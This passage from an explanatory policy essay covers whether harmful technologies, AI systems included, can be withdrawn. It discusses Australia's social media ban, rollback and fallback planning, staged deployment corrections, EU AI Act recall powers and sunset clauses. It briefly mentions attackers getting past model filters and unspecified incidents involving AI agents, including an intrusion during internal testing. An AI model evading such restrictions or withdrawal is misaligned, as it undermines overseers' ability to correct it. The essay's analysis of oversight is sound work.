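| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use (among children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of all the children had an account before the law and none afterwards, but most of them kept using a restricted platform without an account. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had accounts that listed their age as 16 or above, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a virtual private network, and 11% had help from a parent.

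Most children therefore hadn't needed much effort to stay. The survey is better evidence that platforms failed to remove them than that children could not give up social media. Psychiatric researcher Amrit Kaur Purba similarly argued, in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, that passing a restriction is not the same as enforcing it.

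The survey had no comparison group, so the size of the law's effect is uncertain. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children use social media more, so the figures may understate the effect. But they may overstate it if some children didn't report accounts they knew they weren't supposed to have.

A second study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), did include older teenagers. It followed 408 people who were aged 12 to 16 when the law took effect. After three months, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the gap between the two groups widened by 18 percentage points. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

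The wider gap could be an early effect of the law, but the study's main analysis, which compared teenagers just below and just above the age limit, found no clear difference. That analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect, because Barnes and colleagues had planned the sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. Also, anyone who turned 16 just before the follow-up had spent most of the three months under the restriction, which made the two groups more alike. A 12-month follow-up was planned for December 2026.

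There is little evidence so far that the law has made children happier or healthier. Most of the children eSafety surveyed reported little or no change in their wellbeing, although it is early to expect one. The eventual benefit may also be modest, since Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

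The change in what children believe about each other may matter more for lock-in. If social media is a collective trap, as the experiments with college students suggested, leaving becomes easier once children think fewer of their friends are there. Parents, particularly those of 10- to 12-year-olds, also reported less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. In *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to the national law, told CBS News that part of the aim was to reach children early, "before the rot sets in". A child who has never had an account has less to lose by staying off social media than one who has spent three years building friendships there.

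Parliament has since tightened enforcement through a September 2026 law that gave the regulator more power to demand information and raised the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). In December Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Straits Times's *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Reddit is challenging the original law in Australia's highest court.

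Meta's figure is a poor measure of how many children have left. Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15. If eSafety's sample is representative, about 430,000 of them used their own Instagram accounts before the law and 250,000 used their own Facebook accounts. That makes 680,000 accounts if each child had only one on each service. Meta says it removed more than twice as many, so its total probably includes duplicate, unused or reopened accounts.

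Australia is also attempting something harder than a complete shutdown, because platforms have to identify which users are children. Anthropic had a similar problem when the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, so it disabled the model for everyone. Social media companies would lose their adult users if they did the same.

### Which technologies people remember

The QWERTY keyboard layout is famous because people still use it, while few people remember the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check the fit of shoes. American shops had about 10,000 of these machines in the early 1950s, but they had almost disappeared two decades later, after states restricted them because of the radiation.

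This difference can make lock-in look much more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 harmful technologies come into wide use, and society abandons 900 within 20 years and keeps the other 100. If historians write about 60% of those it keeps but only 2% of those it abandons, readers will find 60 cases of persistence and 18 of abandonment. They might conclude that 77% of harmful technologies become locked in, when the true share is 10%.

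The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as it was in the studies of cancelled government algorithms. A technology whose harm nobody has discovered won't appear on anyone's list, however entrenched it is. Historical cases can therefore show how lock-in happens and what has overcome it, but not how likely it is with AI.

### Telling lock-in from usefulness

A technology may also persist because it is worth keeping. One test is whether newcomers with no earlier investment to protect would choose it if they knew everyone else would match their choice. If so, its users probably keep it because it is useful. If not, the next question is whether changing would benefit everyone together enough to justify all the money, time and disruption involved.

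Suppose each of 1,000 offices gets a benefit of 10 a year from system A. System B would give each office 12 a year if all of them used it, but an office using it alone would get only 6. Changing costs each office 5, and the systems will last five years. If all the offices change together, each gains 10 in benefits and pays 5, so they should change. But an office that changes alone loses 20 in benefits and pays 5, so none will change, and the offices are in harmful lock-in.

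If changing costs 15 instead, the offices are right to stay, even though they would choose B if starting again. The note *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with an old technology as stable but inefficient unless the gain from the new one exceeds the switching cost. Staying is stable, but it isn't inefficient if changing would cost everybody more than they gained.

The calculation also has to include effects on people who don't use the system. If each office using A causes outsiders 4 a year in harm and B causes none, switching prevents 20 in harm per office over five years, so it is worthwhile even at a cost of 15. Leaded petrol was partly a case like this. Much of the harm fell on people other than the drivers, so it would have needed regulation even if switching had been easy.

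Researchers could look at what organisations choose when switching is easy. A new firm has no old software to replace, and an office whose contract is ending has to make a decision anyway. If such organisations adopt an AI system as often as existing users keep it, that is some evidence that the system is useful. The evidence weakens as adoption spreads, since a new firm may choose AI only because it can no longer find people trained to work without it.

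### How AI differs

Several features of AI should make it easier to withdraw than the older technologies. A developer can switch off a hosted model for all its users within hours, whereas refrigerators containing CFCs stayed in people's kitchens. Users already have to adapt regularly because developers replace their models within months, and rival companies offer similar models that users could switch to.

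David's account of typewriters suggests that changing models should be easier than changing keyboards. People give most models instructions in ordinary language, so a worker who moves to another has little to relearn. Switching is harder for an organisation that has built hundreds of workflows around one model, as the Pentagon found with Claude, but it is still possible.

Other features make AI harder to withdraw. Leaded petrol disappeared once refineries stopped making it, because drivers burned what was left, but copies of a model with open weights don't run out. A government could still stop its own agencies and large companies from using such a model, but it would struggle to find every private copy.

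AI is also coming into use in many sectors at once. Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources because electricity works the same for customers whichever power station supplies it. AI does different work in a hospital, a bank and a tax office, so each would need its own replacement. A single hospital that stopped using AI might manage by hiring temporary staff, but if every hospital stopped in the same month, they would all compete for the same people.

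Rivalry between states can also make AI systems harder to withdraw. Germany could close its reactors while France kept its own, and could even buy French electricity. A country that stopped using AI for intelligence work or defence against hacking might fall behind one that did not. This is a strong reason to expect resistance to withdrawing military systems, but it hardly applies to a model that assesses benefit claims, since no foreign rival gains much if a government returns that work to its own staff.

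### Dependence on one model and on AI in general

Most of the historical withdrawals replaced one way of doing a job with another. Drivers changed fuels but kept their cars, and Germany gave up nuclear power but kept electricity. These cases are fairly reassuring evidence that society could withdraw a particular AI model, but much weaker evidence that it could stop using AI for work that people no longer know how to do.

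Competition between suppliers protects mainly against dependence on one model. Suppose a firm can use any of three models, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming unavailable during a year. The chance of losing all three is about 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance of something that affects every model at once, such as a shared fault or a government order, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1%, and adding a fourth supplier would barely reduce it.

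Having several suppliers may even increase a firm's dependence on AI in general. A manager with only one model has reason to keep some staff who can work without it, but she may decide she no longer needs those staff once she has three models to choose from.

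## What can keep a deployment reversible?

An organisation can prepare for losing an AI system, much as a hospital installs a generator in case the power fails. The developer has to make some of the preparations because it controls the model, and the organisation using the model has to make others. Both matter because a developer may be able to switch off a model in a minute even if its customers can't work without it. Legislators can also make it easier to decide to withdraw a system.

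### Keeping control of the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before its developer finds a dangerous fault, and 99% of them delete their copies when asked. The other 100 still have working copies, and any of them can put the model online again. Solaiman notes that people who have downloaded a model can more easily weaken or disable its safety controls, so adding safeguards later doesn't solve the problem either.

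The simplest precaution is to host a model first and consider publishing the weights only after a period of use. The developer can then learn from users while it can still revoke their access. As Stable Diffusion's early leak shows, the hosted stage protects the public only if the weights are secure from its first day. Letting only approved researchers download the weights is also unreliable, because the developer can't fully monitor whether the researchers share them.

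Hosting a model limits what outside researchers can learn about it and keeps control of the technology with a few large companies. It also lets a company withdraw a model that users want to keep. OpenAI could not have taken GPT-4o away from its admirers if they had had their own copies. These are good reasons to publish the weights of a model that has proved safe, but publishing them before anyone knows whether the model is safe gives up the chance to correct a mistake.

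Cloud providers offer a partial remedy once a model's weights are public. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that most large-scale AI deployments run on their computers. These providers could help to identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down. They could do nothing about a model small enough to run on a private computer, and private computers can run more capable models every year.

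### Responses short of a shutdown

Most of *Deployment corrections* concerns hosted models, since its authors consider the restrictions they propose largely unenforceable for open ones. They worry that developers will hesitate to withdraw a model because a shutdown can break customers' products and send them to a competitor. They therefore propose five kinds of response, which a developer can combine:

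| Response | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block people who misuse the model, or admit only approved customers | A blocked user opens a new account |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Limits on functions | Filter answers, or stop the model from using other software | Users find a way round the filter |
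| Limits on purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses | The developer doesn't know what customers use the model for |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or delete it | Everything built on the model stops working |

In one of their scenarios, a developer raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes the model much better at long tasks. Political groups then use it to try to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months tracing the culprits before raising it again. Developers already use some of these measures. OpenAI, for instance, restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions but left most others available.

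A partial restriction may not be enough. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers limiting access to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes access for everyone.

Some failures happen too quickly for staff to meet and agree on a response. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest automatic restrictions for dangers that a developer can define in advance, and authority for staff on duty to act on others. In a third scenario, the head of the security team shuts down a model before dawn while the chief executive is asleep. But alarms that are too sensitive will interrupt harmless work, and staff may learn to ignore them.

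Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues mention both cases but fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it.

### Rolling back more than the model

The system that produces an answer includes the model, the program code, the data, the rules for preparing the data, the prompts and the computing environment (Alenezi, 2026, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*). An organisation that wants to restore an earlier version of the system has to restore all of these together.

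Suppose a hospital replaces one model with another in March, rewrites its prompts in April and changes the format of its patient records in May. In June the new model develops a fault, so the hospital brings back the old one. The old model now receives prompts written for the new model and records in a format that nobody has tested it on. It may do worse than it did in February, and possibly worse than the faulty model. To avoid this, the hospital needs a copy of the whole system from February and a way to convert three months of newer records to the old format.

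Even a perfect copy can become outdated, because the patients or diseases may have changed since the hospital last used it. The hospital also needs to keep testing the old version on recent cases. Alenezi acknowledges that the research consists mostly of reviews, surveys and reports from single organisations, so it is uncertain how much these practices improve results.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot whose skills were upgraded in six rounds. When every upgrade was installed immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With checks before and after each upgrade, it completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. When an upgraded skill began to behave differently after installation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. Results from a simulated robot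 are a poor guide to how often rollback would fail in a hospital or a bank, but they are a good reason to test a rollback before relying on it.

### Is a fallback worth the cost?

If no earlier version is safe, users need a fallback, which might be another company's model, ordinary software or people. Suppose a system is worth £1 million a month to a firm and has a 10% chance each year of forced removal. Without a fallback, the firm would need 12 months to replace the system and would lose £12 million, so its expected loss is £1.2 million a year. With one, it could replace the system within a month, which reduces the expected loss to £100,000 a year. The fallback therefore avoids an expected loss of £1.1 million a year. If it costs £600,000 a year to maintain, it is worth having as long as the yearly chance of removal is above about 5.5%.

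This assumes that the fallback works as well as the original. If it provides only 60% of the value until the firm has a full replacement, it avoids an expected loss of £660,000 a year, which is only just more than it costs. If it also fails one time in five, the figure falls to £528,000, which is less than it costs. Testing the fallback regularly can therefore matter as much as having one.

A second supplier is often the easiest fallback to maintain, because a firm can send it some work every day and know that the arrangement works. But it doesn't protect against an order or a fault that affects every model.

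Firms that consider only their own losses will spend too little on fallbacks, because fallbacks also benefit everyone else. If most users have them, a regulator can withdraw a dangerous model with less disruption, and fewer people will have reason to resist the withdrawal. This is a good argument for requiring fallbacks in services such as hospitals and power networks. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write such requirements into their contracts, though they warn that customers may ignore them or build inadequate backups. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

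### Staff, rehearsals and notice

Keeping enough staff to replace a system completely would often cancel the savings from using it. The benefits agency that handed its claims to a model in stages would need to keep 80 of its 100 case workers to process all 10,000 monthly claims in an emergency. But if only 3,000 of those claims were urgent, 24 workers could process them and leave the rest until the agency hired more people. The agency would still make most of its savings, and nobody with an urgent claim would have to wait.

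The 24 workers would also need regular practice without the model, though how much is uncertain. The Polish doctors who may have lost some skill after AI was introduced were still doing many examinations without it, so occasional practice may not be enough. The agency could measure any loss of skill by having each worker decide a sample of claims without the model every month and comparing the results over time.

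In a rehearsal, managers switch the system off for a day, or for a random 5% of cases, and record what stops working across the organisation. This can reveal uses that nobody had listed. Alenezi mentions "undeclared consumers", programs that depend on a model's output without the model's operators knowing. The Pentagon might have removed Claude faster if its commands had looked for such uses before the order. But in a one-day rehearsal, staff can work late to hide a backlog that would become unmanageable in a month. A rehearsal may also harm the people whose cases it delays, so managers would do better to start with work that isn't urgent.

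Notice gives customers time to prepare for a planned retirement, but the 90 days OpenAI gave for o3 would be too short for an office that needs 16 weeks to check its workflows. Notice also doesn't help in an emergency, when waiting would prolong the danger.

Some developers make longer commitments. Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date for each new model, which lets customers plan. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could bring an old model back. But a guaranteed period of service could make an emergency withdrawal a breach of contract. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that any such guarantee include an exception for dangerous faults, so that a developer isn't under pressure to restore a model before fixing the problem.

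### What the EU can order

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, allows the EU to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission can first ask a developer for documents and information (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*). It can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*). Finally, it can request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have.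 A developer could recall a hosted model by switching it off for European users. If it had published the weights, it could stop offering them but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

So far the Commission has mainly used the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

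On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, such as how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter to the European Council that urges EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, up to removing models from the market. The Commission had not announced any such removal.

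It is therefore too early to tell whether the Commission would order the withdrawal of a popular model, or whether the developer would obey. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, less than two months of its European revenue. If the company expected to pay only once, it might prefer the fine to a long withdrawal. But it would have to consider lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the loss of customers unwilling to use a model in defiance of a regulator.

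Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a recall would not have prevented it.

### Expiry dates

A power to withdraw an AI system is useful only if someone decides to use it. A sunset clause, which ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless someone renews it, forces a decision. Under an ordinary contract, an official who doubts a system has to persuade colleagues to end it, whereas a sunset clause means that those who want to keep the system have to argue for it. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose has a similar advantage, because wider use requires new evidence.

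American surveillance law suggests that legislators often renew temporary measures but sometimes use the expiry deadline to change them. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave the government new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it later renewed several times. But in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, another deadline helped critics end the practice. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

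An expiry date can also end a measure that most people want to keep. The US ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, although polls showed majority support for it. These cases suggest that a deadline has more effect when opponents have new evidence or legislators are divided, but they can't show how often sunset clauses work, since Congress might have changed the laws anyway.

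For an AI system, the expiry date has to come before the organisation loses its alternative. The benefits agency could still have managed without its model after five quarters, but not after six, so a one-year contract would have expired in time and a two-year contract would not. To keep renewal from becoming automatic, a government could require a recent rehearsal and an independent count of the system's errors before each renewal. It would also have to publish the results, because an agency that has promised savings has an interest in approving its own system.

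### Promises made before release

Developers can also decide before releasing a model what would make them restrict or withdraw it. They may find it easier to choose a strict limit then, while no customers depend on the product and nobody has to admit a mistake. For example, a company could commit to restricting a model to approved customers if anyone used it to design a dangerous pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds in advance and naming who will decide whether the model has crossed one.

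The company may still change its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its safety policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

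There is a serious argument for this change, since a company that pauses alone gains little safety if its rivals keep going. But a company is most tempted to take risks in a close race, so the new condition removes the commitment when it is most needed. A pledge that a company can rewrite on its own is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes stop work after an incident, though they decide for themselves when to resume.

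Governments can make some promises harder to abandon. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, if a developer offers to reduce a serious risk during talks with the European Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. An agreement between rivals to pause under the same conditions would address the fear of falling behind more directly, but it would need a way to check that everyone complied.

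### Could withdrawal become too easy?

A government that can quickly withdraw a dangerous model could also use that power against a developer that has criticised it. A California court found that the US government had unlawfully punished Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Foreign users can also lose access because of their nationality. When the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, the European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Countries that fear a sudden loss of access may turn to open-weight models, and dangerous models would then be harder for anyone to withdraw.

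Governments can reduce the risk of abuse without giving up the power to order withdrawals. The law could require them to give specific reasons, which the order against Fable 5 lacked, to set an early expiry date for each order, and to let a court review it quickly. Under Article 93, a request must be "necessary and appropriate", but only the clause on risk reduction mentions an evaluation that has found a serious and substantiated concern. Applying the same test to withdrawals would make abuse harder, with an exception for emergencies when waiting for an evaluation would be dangerous.

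The possibility of withdrawal may also discourage investment. Suppose a firm can spend €20 million on a system that will earn €5 million a year for five years. Ignoring interest, it expects a gain of €5 million. If there is a 10% chance each year that a regulator will end the project before it earns that year's income, expected earnings fall from €25 million to about €18.4 million, and the firm won't invest. This is a loss to society if the regulator acts arbitrarily, but if it withdraws only harmful systems, deterring investment in systems likely to cause harm is part of the purpose. Reliable withdrawal can also speed up investment in safe systems, because a government that knows it can correct a mistake has less reason to delay a release.

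Developers may draw the same conclusion and test their models less thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition could lead companies to play down risks before a release and depend too much on fixing them later. Even a fast withdrawal can't undo harm already done, so it is a poor substitute for testing.

The most difficult objection is that some users rely on the system. Some people with disabilities described GPT-4o as a critical aid, and O'Brien and colleagues note that shutting down a model in certain industries could lead to deaths. A developer can keep the model available to these users while withdrawing it from others, or help them move to a fallback before withdrawing it. Neither option works if the model endangers the people who depend on it, as some lawsuits over GPT-4o allege. A longer notice period then protects some users but prolongs the danger to others, so whoever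 sets it needs evidence about both groups.
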